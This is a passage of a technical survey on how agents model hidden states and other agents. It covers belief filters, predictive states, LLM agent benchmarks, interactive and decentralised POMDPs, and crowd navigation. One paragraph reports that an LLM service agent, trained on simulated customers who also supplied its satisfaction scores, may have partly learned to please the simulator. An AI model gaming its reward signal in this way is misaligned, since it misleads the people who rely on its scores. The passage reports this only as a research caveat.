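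### Extending the result to hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers policies that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

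The second extension covers partial observability. It applies even to a world in which every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. A robot that cannot see whether the door has opened can still bet on how often it will open. After betting, it can move at random, since it will eventually make all the required pushes, and it will win or lose without ever finding out which. Only the bet requires skill, and that choice depends on p.

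Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations rather than hidden states. In a world with only one possible observation, an agent can be optimal at such goals and know nothing about the hidden state. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result, because moving at random would no longer be the best way to finish. The theorem therefore describes what an agent must know to satisfy a judge who can see the hidden state, and few deployed agents have such a judge.

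A further result shows that simpler bets are enough to recover p from a deterministic policy. Each bet is a goal with two alternatives, such as the door opening r times in a row or failing to open s times in a row. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

### Predictive states and the memory they require

Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced predictive state representations in 2001. The agent stores the probability that each of a few chosen tests would succeed, instead of using hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions together with an outcome to look for in the observations that follow.

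For the hospital door, one test is "look at the lock, and the camera reads 'locked'". If the door is locked with probability p, the test succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. This probability is 0.42 at the start, 0.786 after a "locked" reading and 0.155 after an "open" one. Each of these numbers determines p, so the prediction can replace the belief. A POMDP with N hidden states never needs more than N tests. A builder can check the predictions against the camera's log without learning whether the door was locked.

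*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses such tests to show when an agent must have memory. Suppose the robot looked at the lock a moment ago and now faces a blank wall. It must bet on whether another look would read "locked". Its present view is the same whether the first reading was "locked" or "open", so a robot that kept nothing from the first look has to bet the same way in both cases. If it always bets on "open", it wins 21.4% of the time after a "locked" reading, when betting on "locked" would win 78.6%. Its regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is 1 − 0.214/0.786 = 0.73. After an "open" reading its regret is zero, so the average is 0.36. Always betting on "locked" averages 0.41, and tossing a coin falls in between.

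A robot whose average regret on such pairs is below 0.36 must therefore store information that distinguishes the two histories. More generally, if two histories call for opposite bets and the better bet wins with probability at least ½ + γ in each, an agent that cannot tell them apart has an average regret of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). Nayebi calls this stored information "belief-like memory". The result allows random policies and requires low regret only on average over the tests, whereas Richens and colleagues required competence on every goal.

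Bets at even odds reveal which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not by how much. Nayebi proves that, in general, we cannot recover the predictive state from these bets, even if the agent bets perfectly. Letting the agent choose between betting on the test and a lottery of known probability solves this, because the agent should switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance exceeds its estimate for the test. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect bettor reveals each probability to within 0.05. The guarantee weakens quickly for imperfect bettors, allowing a root-mean-square error of 0.15 at an average regret of 1%.

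The same trick works on the hospital robot if a tester changes the length of the long route. A robot that takes a 7-minute long route, but prefers the short route when the long one takes 9 minutes, is acting as if the door is locked with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. (This assumes it is trying to keep its average time down.)

### What the theorems leave open

All three papers infer a model from an agent's choices. They do not show that the model is stored in one place, that anyone could read it, or that the agent plans with it, as Richens and colleagues stress. An LLM agent that keeps its whole transcript meets the memory requirement trivially, since it never merges two histories, and it may work out each prediction from scratch. A hand-built filter also meets the requirement. The theorems imply that a broadly competent agent must encode some predictions, but they give no reason to prefer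 learned memory to an explicit belief.

The model also does not need to be accurate about anything the tests leave out. A robot that has only worked at night may bet perfectly on the night staff's habits but badly during the day. Nayebi shows that if the tests cover both situations and the right bet differs between them, an agent must keep track of which situation it is in to achieve low regret. Even an agent that bets perfectly cannot answer some questions from transition probabilities alone, such as whether a door that stayed shut when the robot pushed it would have opened if the robot had waited.

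Finally, each theorem assumes that the agent's competence has already been established. The small test world of Richens and colleagues has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Betting on 100 attempts at each combination, with every possible threshold, would take about 200,000 bets. Nobody has a comparable record for an LLM agent in a hospital or a company's software, so experiments are needed to show whether such an agent tracks hidden facts well.

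### Does an LLM agent benefit from a belief it can query?

The easiest way to obtain an LLM's beliefs is to ask for them, but the answers can be poor. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports tests of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models in games where players cannot see everything. The models' stated beliefs differed from the correct ones, calculated for equilibrium play, by 0.25 to 0.29 in total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability that two distributions give to any event. On average, the stated beliefs were less accurate than beliefs that are never updated, and they were more accurate in only 15 of 159 comparisons. The actions of Qwen and Mistral agreed with their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but OLMo's did not. A network's internal activity may still contain better estimates than its stated beliefs.

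In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving an LLM agent an accurate belief from outside helps it. They used three text-based environments: ALFWorld, a household simulator; ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out school science tasks in a ten-room house; and BabyAI, a grid where the agent sees only nearby squares. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two ways of organising its reasoning.

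In the belief condition, the agent could ask where an object was and receive a ranked list of possible places. The module began with the places the game allowed and removed each one the agent had searched without success. In the simulation condition, a checker showed the agent whether a proposed action was valid. A third condition offered both.

Agents with both a simulator and a belief about the present state did better than the plain agent in every case, and generally better than agents with only one of the two. The two correct different mistakes. A simulator catches an attempt to open something that isn't there, but it doesn't directly show how uncertain the agent is about the present. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a car about to change lanes, a simulator may sample several futures in which the blind spot is empty, while a belief that includes uncertainty about the blind spot gives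 the driver a reason to look first.

Sonnet, the strongest of the three models, already solved most of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and beliefs made it only slightly faster there. Beliefs helped it substantially in BabyAI, where it had more room to improve. The simulator made little difference in BabyAI, probably because Sonnet rarely attempted invalid actions. These results partly support the view that a capable model needs no filter, although beliefs still helped Sonnet on the harder task.

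Two further comparisons tested where the benefit came from. The first gave Llama and Qwen a memory of what they had already seen, but no list of where unseen objects might be. This helped in some settings, but beliefs consistently helped more. In the second, objects in ALFWorld were much more likely to be in some places than in others. Agents that received the possible places in random order, without probabilities, succeeded about as often as agents that saw the probabilities, but took longer. This is what one would expect from a search, since either method eventually finds the object. With ten possible places and the paper's formula for how likely each one is, looking in the likeliest places first takes 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

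These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of the belief's form from the effect of the information in it. The belief module contained the game's rules for placing objects, which the memory-only agent did not have. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the module, it used up its actions searching more sensible places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the module, it received a short list of places that included the garbage can. Writing the same list into the prompt might have helped as much.

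The study also used beliefs written by hand for each environment, so it shows that accurate beliefs are useful but not how to obtain them elsewhere. Six and colleagues built Pinductor, which removes some of this manual work by writing models from observations. They also measured how uncertain and how accurate its beliefs were, but only as a diagnostic, because that check requires the true hidden state.

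### A filter for the Tiger problem

Chattopadhayay and Halder went further by hiding the history from the LLM. Their engine runs a Bayes filter, and the LLM (GPT-4o) receives only the resulting probabilities. They tested it on the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors, and on a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each of which may be vulnerable. One comparison agent received only the latest observation, and another kept a belief in its own words.

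| | Latest observation only | Belief in words | Bayes filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: safe door opened | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Tiger: average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| Network: average return | −5.4 | 7.9 | −2.8 |
| Network: 95% interval | −17.4 to 7.0 | −5.2 to 21.1 | −16.0 to 10.7 |

In the Tiger problem, both comparison agents opened a door on their first turn in every episode, relying on a single reading that is right 85% of the time. The agent with the filter listened 1.45 more times on average. The written belief did not change behaviour, and its recorded value stayed at 50–50.

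The advantage is plausible but uncertain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same engine again as a baseline for another experiment, it succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%), close to the 80% of the agents without it. On the network task, the intervals overlap so much that we cannot distinguish the methods by their returns. The agent with the written belief was less consistent on that task, though, in its choices when two histories implied the same true belief.

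The experiment also lacks the most important comparison for this choice, which is with ReAct, an agent that reads a growing log of its own reasoning, actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to include it, but their budget did not allow it. Beating an agent that sees only one observation is little evidence of how the explicit model would perform against one that remembers them all. The Tiger problem requires only a count of sounds, which a current model may well be able to keep from the log.

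### Keeping rival explanations in memory

Long-running agents often store conclusions instead of raw logs, and a wrong conclusion can persist. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service time out. The agent may record that the service has failed and then avoid it, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the record. The paper's system, BeliefMem, keeps several explanations, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests, and gives each a score.

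New evidence of strength Δ raises a score from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a rival explanation cuts the score to 0.25. Two pieces of supporting evidence of strength 0.5 raise a score of 0.7 to 0.85 and then to 0.925. The formula treats pieces of evidence as independent, so several timeouts from one brief outage count several times, just like repeated glare. The scores of rival explanations need not add up to 1 and, according to the appendix, are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

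With Qwen3-Next-80B as the model, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks using half the available memories, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% for an agent without memory. With all the memories, it did better in familiar homes, but its success rate in unfamiliar ones fell from 61.2% to 53.8%, slightly below the best rival. On LoCoMo, which tests question answering about long conversations, BeliefMem with GPT-4o averaged 42.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 39.7 for the next best system.

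When Liao and colleagues replaced BeliefMem's scored alternatives with single conclusions, success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7%. Much of the difference must come from other parts of the design, because the best rival system, which by their own account also stores single conclusions, reached 54.0%. A more direct test of keeping alternatives involved planting false conclusions in memory. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as memory with single conclusions did.

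### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so it is unclear whether the best models still need help. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of agents that operate a computer, examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. Failures clustered where some of the relevant state was hidden, and all the agents were weak at recovering and tracking it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take under 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of the longest tasks, which take more than two and a quarter hours.

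Longer tasks are harder for many reasons, and no agent in the benchmark had an explicit belief, so the results cannot show that one would have helped. They are some evidence against the idea that a long record is enough by itself, at least for the models of mid-2026. The missing experiment would give a current frontier model the full log and the same background facts as the filter, then measure how much adding the filter improves the model's performance.

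### Criteria for choosing

An explicit belief needs a list of hidden states, so the first question is whether anyone can write that list. The hospital door has only two hidden states. Nobody can list every state a software project might be in, so an LLM that reads its log is the practical choice there. Even then, the few hidden facts that could lead to disaster may be easy to list. For example, a coding agent can keep a separate estimate of whether it is connected to the live system or a test copy, and check before deleting anything if there is even a small chance that it is on the live system.

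An explicit belief is a better choice when the stakes are high, mainly because of rare events. An agent can do well on average, in a benchmark or in the bets of Richens and colleagues, while ignoring a danger that occurs once in a thousand trips. With a written model, a reviewer can at least check whether that danger is included. When mistakes are small and easy to undo, a filter may not be worth building, especially if the LLM already does the task well.

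Some agents must also leave a record that an investigator or a ward manager can check. An LLM's own account of its beliefs is a weak substitute. A stored probability explains a decision only if the agent acts on it, and a tester can check this by interfering with the belief. When Chattopadhayay and Halder stopped their filter from taking in new sounds, the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes, so its choices clearly depended on the probabilities it was given.

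A builder can mix the two designs. In the hospital robot, a trained network can turn camera images into "locked" or "open" readings, a filter can combine those readings with the locking times, and the full log can stay on disk for diagnosing faults. If an LLM given the log and the same locking times and error rates later chooses better routes in tests on the hospital's records, the builder can remove the filter.

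## Modelling other agents

The robot cannot see whether the hospital door is locked, but the lock has no goals and does not change because the robot is approaching. The porter in the corridor has goals and beliefs, which the robot also cannot see. He learns from one meeting to the next, and his actions depend partly on what he expects the robot to do. A planner that models him as an obstacle with a fixed chance of being in the way leaves all of this out.

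### The porter's type

An agent type is a hypothesis about another agent's goals, beliefs and way of choosing. Suppose there are two types of porter. A yielding porter gives way to the robot 90% of the time and a hurried one 20%, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 that the porter it meets is yielding. In a narrow stretch of corridor, the robot can go or wait. Waiting takes 15 seconds. If the robot goes, it loses no time if the porter gives way, but if he does not, the two block each other and the robot loses 60 seconds.

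The porter gives way with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so going loses 0.31 × 60 = 18.6 seconds on average and the robot should wait. Going is better if the probability that he gives way exceeds 0.75.

The robot can also watch the porter approach. Yielding porters slow down 80% of the time and hurried ones 30%, so the robot can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about his type based on whether he slows down.

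| What the robot sees | Probability he is yielding | Probability he gives way | Average loss from going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.69 | 18.6 s | Wait |
| He slows down | 0.862 | 0.803 | 11.8 s | Go |
| He does not slow down | 0.40 | 0.48 | 31.2 s | Wait |

A robot that watches first loses 12.9 seconds on average instead of 15. If it knew the porter's type it would lose 8.7, and if it knew what he was about to do, 4.7. The gap between the last two figures is there because even a yielding porter sometimes walks on. (The table assumes that slowing down is evidence only of his type. In practice a porter who slows may already be making room, which would make the evidence stronger.)

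### What a fixed probability leaves out

An ordinary POMDP can include the porter without types, by writing "gives way with probability 0.69" into the transition model. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published 2005) identifies two problems that arise when a planner treats another agent as noise in this way.

An agent that uses a fixed probability for another agent's behaviour cannot learn from repeated meetings. If the robot always assumes a 0.69 probability that the porter will give way, it waits every time and loses 150 seconds over ten meetings with the same porter. A robot that models porters as different types might go at the first meeting, even without watching for signs of slowing. This loses 3.6 seconds more than waiting on average, but it gives the robot evidence of the porter's type. If the porter gives way, the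 probability that he will do so next time rises to 0.84, and if he doesn't, it falls to 0.36. If the robot then goes at later meetings only if he gave way at the first, its average loss at each one falls to 11.3 seconds, and it saves about 30 seconds over the ten meetings.

The other is that treating the second agent as noise makes the agent's evidence look weaker than it is. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show this with a version of the Tiger problem in which a second agent is also listening and opening doors, and the tiger moves at random whenever either agent opens one. After two growls from the same side, an agent that models the other as noise, opening each door 10% of the time, assigns a probability of 0.953 to the tiger being on that side, because the tiger may have moved between growls. But if the other agent also started with no information, it would not have opened a door after a single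 growl. An agent that works this out knows that the tiger has not moved, so it assigns a probability of 0.970. The expected reward for opening the door on the opposite side is then 6.7, instead of the 4.8 predicted by the noise model.

An experiment on a person, unlike one on a lock, may also unintentionally change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note this risk in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field. A porter whom the robot has blocked for a minute may be less willing to give way tomorrow. If porters learn that the robot always waits for anyone who keeps walking, yielding porters may stop slowing down too, and the robot could then no longer infer a porter's type from whether they slow down.

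### The freezing robot

In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a dense crowd predicts where everyone will walk without accounting for how they will respond to it. Every way forward then appears to cross somebody's path, so the robot stops or makes a needless detour.

Trautman (2013) proves in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can fail to find an acceptable route through a crowd even with perfect predictions. If the robot knows the exact path each person will take and treats those paths as fixed, it can only use the space they leave free. As more people enter the same area, that space shrinks and the best remaining route gets worse without limit. Uncertainty about the paths makes the problem worse, because the robot must then keep clear of a large area around each person.

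Even two people walking shoulder to shoulder can fill a corridor, although both would step aside for someone coming the other way. In one run in a university cafeteria, a robot that did not expect people to cooperate swerved so far to avoid them that it hit a wall.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair at every moment:

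1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α is a number just below 1. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations of paths in which people nearly collide therefore become very unlikely, and in the most likely combinations everyone changes course slightly. The robot follows its own path from the most likely combination.

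In the joint model, the robot expects people to cooperate but revises that expectation when the evidence contradicts it. If someone keeps walking towards it, the robot predicts that they are less likely to yield and goes round them. Trautman rejects a simpler model that predicts how people will react to whatever path the robot picks. That model assumes everyone will get out of the way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

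Trautman tested the method in 488 runs through a busy Caltech dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version, which also modelled where people were heading, did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people well but expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another common kind of planner, which reacts only to what is near it, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

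The hospital robot can make the same mistake with a single porter. If its builder models how porters walk using recordings made with no robot in the corridor, the data will show them walking straight down the middle. The robot will then predict that porters never give way, so it will always wait.

Sixteen years on, the assumption is still common. *NavThinker* (2026) reports that many navigation systems train their predictor of human movement separately and pass its output to the planner as a fixed input. *NavThinker*'s own predictions depend on what the robot does. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) comes closer to the porter example, since its robot infers how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead it plans. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the difficulty by having the robot join a group already going its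 way. They tested it on replayed recordings of people and on simulated people who react to the robot. The results can differ because people in a recording cannot step aside for the robot.

### Fixed types or learned models

With fixed types, the agent chooses among complete descriptions of behaviour that it already has. According to Albrecht and Stone, an expert can write these descriptions, the agent can learn them from earlier encounters, or a program can generate them from the task. Fixed types let the agent adapt quickly. In the porter example, seeing him give way once is enough to make going the better choice next time.

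A learned model starts with less information and needs more data. The simplest is fictitious play, a method from 1951 that treats the other agent as choosing each action with a fixed but unknown probability, and estimates that probability by counting how often the agent has chosen the action. A robot that starts with every probability equally plausible needs to see the porter give way three times in a row before going is clearly the better choice. More flexible models are harder to learn. For instance, if the robot represents the porter as a small machine with internal states, finding the machine that fits his behaviour is NP-complete.

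Fixed types can fail when the porter matches none of them. Suppose a porter gives way 65% of the time. Over many meetings, his record fits the yielding type better than the hurried one, so a robot that keeps going becomes increasingly sure that he will give way 90% of the time. It expects to lose 6 seconds per meeting but actually loses 21 on average, while waiting would take 15. The robot makes the same mistake with any porter whose true rate is between 58% and 75%. A robot that counted how often the porter gives way would eventually find the correct rate.

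The two approaches combine well. A type can be any rule that turns a history into predictions, so the builder can add a third type, "someone else", that predicts from counts of past actions. It will predict badly at first and do worse than the written types if one of them is right, but it will overtake them if they are all wrong. Albrecht and Stone describe methods of this kind and cite experiments in which an agent did well without the true type in its set, as long as the set included a sufficiently similar one.

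A porter's type can also change, so one who is relaxed at midnight may be in a hurry at the end of his shift. The builder can allow for this in the prediction step of the belief update by giving each type a small probability of changing into another between meetings.

A third option is to let a network learn whatever it needs about other agents while it learns to act. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained a system to play Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. One version also had to predict which player would win and the order in which the players would finish. At its best, this version won 75.3% of 1,000 games against the version without the extra predictions, though it was worse early in training. This is evidence that such predictions help the network keep useful information. It is not evidence that the network models the other players as agents, because it did not have to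 predict anybody's beliefs or next move.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used the approach for customer service at a food delivery company. They trained an LLM agent on conversations with simulated customers who differed in hidden ways, such as how much they disclosed and whether compensation would satisfy them. The agent had to satisfy customers while keeping compensation within a budget, and it outperformed the commercial models they compared it with. But the simulated customers also supplied the satisfaction scores, so the agent may have partly learned to please the simulator.

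### Beliefs about beliefs

The porter is also predicting the robot, so a type with a fixed chance of giving way doesn't fully model him. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) can represent such predictions. Its state consists of the physical state and a model of the other agent. The model may be a simple rule, such as fictitious play, or a complete decision maker with its own beliefs, observations and rewards. Those beliefs may include a model of the first agent.

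To update its belief after acting, the agent goes through each combination of physical state and model that it considers possible:

1. Use the model to predict what the other agent did.
2. Predict how the physical state changed, given both agents' actions.
3. Weight the result by the probability of what the agent itself observed.
4. Work out what the other agent might have observed, and update the beliefs inside the model accordingly.

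An ordinary POMDP lacks the last step, in which the robot updates its belief about what the porter believes. The robot would do this after flashing a light where the porter can see it, for example. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can observe or alter another's model directly, so the robot can change the porter's mind only by doing something he can notice.

The beliefs can nest without end, since the robot may have beliefs about the porter's beliefs about the robot's beliefs. To make the problem computable, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a fixed level. A level-0 agent treats the other as noise. A level-1 agent models the other as level 0, a level-2 agent can model it as level 1 or below, and so on.

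The level at which a builder stops can reverse the decision. Suppose the porter now acts in his own interest. Giving way takes him 5 seconds and getting blocked takes him 20, so he gives way if he thinks the probability that the robot will go is above 0.25. A level-0 porter assumes the robot goes half the time. A level-0 robot assumes, as before, that the porter gives way 69% of the time.

| Level | What the robot does | What the porter does |
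|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waits, since 0.69 is below 0.75 | Gives way, since 0.5 is above 0.25 |
| 1 | Goes, expecting a level-0 porter to give way | Walks on, expecting a level-0 robot to wait |
| 2 | Waits, expecting a level-1 porter to walk on | Gives way, expecting a level-1 robot to go |

In this model, each agent above level 0 expects the other to be exactly one level below it. The pattern repeats indefinitely as the levels rise, so reasoning more deeply is not always better. A level-1 robot that meets a level-1 porter gets stuck. The robot does best when it is one level above the porter it meets. Since it can't know his level in advance, it can treat each level as a possible type of porter. It should go if the probability of meeting a porter who gives way is above 0.75.

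Greater depth also takes much more computation. If the agent considers M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP of level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses sampling to approximate the solution with less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies the other agent, predicting its behaviour as if it could see the whole state. Planning then takes only polynomial time, and the prediction is good when the other agent observes the state accurately. This works for a porter in a well-lit corridor, but it would fail if he were walking towards a locked door that he believed was open, because the model would predict that he turns back at once.

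For most builders, a sensible start is one level above treating other agents as noise. Another level is worth adding if it changes the chosen action in situations that actually arise, and if records suggest that the people or machines involved reason about the agent, as porters do once they have learned that the robot always waits.

### When learners model each other

Learning does not remove the difficulty, because the other agent may be learning at the same time. Suppose two identical delivery robots meet every night at a narrow doorway. They get through only if one goes and the other waits, and they waste the same amount of time whether both go or both wait. Each uses fictitious play, estimating from past behaviour how often the other goes, and goes if the estimate is less than half the time. Both start as though they had seen the other go once and wait one and a half times, so both go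 on the first night, both wait on the second, and they continue to alternate in step without ever getting through.

| Meeting | Each robot's estimate that the other goes | What both do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Go |
| 2 | 0.57 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.44 | Go |
| 4 | 0.55 | Wait |

The two robots never get through. Each robot's estimate approaches one half, as if the other were tossing a coin, although the other's behaviour follows a perfectly regular pattern. Fictitious play models only agents that act with fixed probabilities. Neither robot does, so each assigns zero probability to the way the other actually behaves.

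Game theorists say that such beliefs lack a grain of truth. Albrecht and Stone describe a well-known 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If each player's beliefs give a positive probability to every event that can really happen, the players' predictions come arbitrarily close to what actually happens, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. But Albrecht and Stone also cite later proofs that in some games the players cannot both predict correctly and act optimally on their predictions.

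The condition is hard to meet because adding a hypothesis to each robot's list also changes the robots that the lists must describe. If the builder adds "a robot that uses fictitious play" to each list, neither robot uses plain fictitious play any longer, so each list still omits the other robot's actual strategy. I-POMDPs have the same gap at whatever level the nesting stops. For example, two level-1 agents consider only level-0 opponents, so neither includes the other among its possible opponents.

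*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. It defines a class of environments large enough to contain other Bayesian agents that reason over the same class, so every such agent gives the others some positive probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements, so that players end up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. These policies are "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually become right but may never be able to tell when they have. Such beliefs can therefore exist, but they can't be implemented in a real machine such as a delivery robot.

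The two robots at the doorway have simpler ways to decide which goes first. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to go or wait, exactly one would go in half of their attempts. A rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first would work every time, but somebody has to give it to both robots in advance.

### Teams that plan together

When one organisation controls all the agents and they share a goal, it can plan for them jointly. The standard model for this is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) defines it as a POMDP with several agents. The next state and the reward depend on everyone's actions, but each agent must act on its own observations alone. A solution is one policy per agent, and a planner computes these policies together before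 the agents set out. In the doorway example, the solution is the serial-number rule.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents and a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Because NEXP is known to be larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs, whereas researchers only suspect this for ordinary POMDPs.

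In the proof, the planner must cover a grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. At run time, each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names the tile for it. The team loses reward if the squares are the same but the tiles differ, or if the squares are adjacent and the tiles don't match. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two compatible tiles. The problem is hard because they can't. Each must answer correctly whatever the other has seen, so together their policies must contain a valid tiling of the entire grid. For a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, picking the two squares at random takes only 40 steps, but each policy needs an answer for more than a million squares.

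A single agent can plan from a belief about the state instead of its full history, but a member of a team needs more than that belief because its best action also depends on what its teammates have seen and will therefore do. If the agents always share all their observations, the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP with a larger set of actions. For hospital robots on a wireless network, sharing observations is usually the better choice, and a planner needs the full Dec-POMDP only where messages are slow, unreliable or use too many resources.

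### A customer who can also act

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an LLM agent at a phone company and a customer can work together to fix the customer's phone. The agent can see the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can see the phone or turn off airplane mode. The paper describes this situation as a Dec-POMDP, but nobody solves the Dec-POMDP. The LLM must work out what is wrong and guide the customer through the repair.

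A second LLM plays the customer and has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone. The main telecom test has 114 tasks, drawn from 2,285 that a program built by combining simple faults. The agent succeeds only if the phone and the account end up in the right condition. Some customers have a persona, such as a retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and volunteers no information.

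To separate reasoning from cooperation, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with no customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools. Success rates were lower with a customer, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. This difference reflects more than the ability to predict a person, because the agent with a customer also had to draw out the facts, give clear instructions and cope with mistakes. Giving that agent a complete list of the required steps improved its results, especially for o4-mini. The agents therefore had difficulty both working out the repair and getting another person to carry it out.

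In 2025 the best of the four models tested solved 49% of the telecom tasks. The leading models now score about 99% on *τ²-Bench Telecom*, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, so the test is no longer useful for comparing them. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company that created the series, adds tests with spoken conversations and with large collections of company documents. The best score on the documents test rose from 25.5% to 37.4% between March and May 2026 (Barres, 2026), but much of the difficulty in that test is finding information rather than dealing with the customer.

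A score of 99% also depends on which LLM plays the customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four models on three of the benchmark's domains and changed only the customer LLM. On the retail tasks, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. All four models did best with Sonnet 5 in every domain. The models' ranking changed less than their scores, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing agents than for predicting how often they will succeed.

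### Predicting people in action

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others theory of mind, and they often test it with stories. In one, Anna puts her keys in a drawer, someone moves them while she is out, and the person being tested has to say where she will look. An LLM can answer correctly without being able to use the same insight at work, where nobody prompts it to consider what someone believes. An agent helping a customer has to infer unprompted, from a few vague messages, that the customer may be looking at the wrong screen, and change its instructions. In the hidden-information games of *Instrumenting Failure*, small open models stated poor beliefs and acted on them only loosely.

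Simulated users offer a more direct test, because an LLM that plays a customer is predicting what a real customer would do next. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with real people and kept the agent and the scoring the same. It then measured how much the behaviour of 31 models differed from that of the real people.

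*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulators on the same 351 real sessions. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Rating agents as real users do | Matching users as a group | Matching individual sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own, with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |

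All three simulators reproduce users' general behaviour fairly well, but they are much worse at rating agents as real users would. Assuming no ties, SimulatorArena ordered 30 of the 36 pairs among the nine agents as real users did (a rank correlation of 0.67), and the Sonnet 5 simulator ordered 26 (0.44). The paper also gives examples of simulated users who supplied too much technical help or accepted an answer too readily. An agent that has practised on such users may be unprepared for a customer who does neither.

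This evidence is indirect, since playing a customer from a script is a different task from working out what an unfamiliar customer believes. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) tested the agent's side by having LLM agents draw lessons from past tasks and apply them to new ones. This helped on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, where the customer can only talk, but slightly lowered success on the telecom tasks. With the lessons, the agents more often solved a telecom task at least once in three attempts, but never all three times. The paper suggests two causes for the telecom results: the faults come in too many combinations for a past lesson to fit, and customers who act for themselves are harder to predict.

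As with the rest of the model, an LLM can supply a first guess at how often porters give way, but the builder needs records to check that guess, and records accumulate slowly. If porters gave way at 69 of 100 meetings, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. That range still includes 75%, the rate at which the robot should go instead of waiting.

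## Modelling what one person values

The robot needs to know the porter's goals only to predict what he will do, but the ward's goals determine which trips are good. Most planning methods take the reward function as given, so a builder who is unsure of it has to guess, and the robot then acts as if the guess were certain. The robot can instead treat the reward as another hidden part of the state and keep a belief about it.

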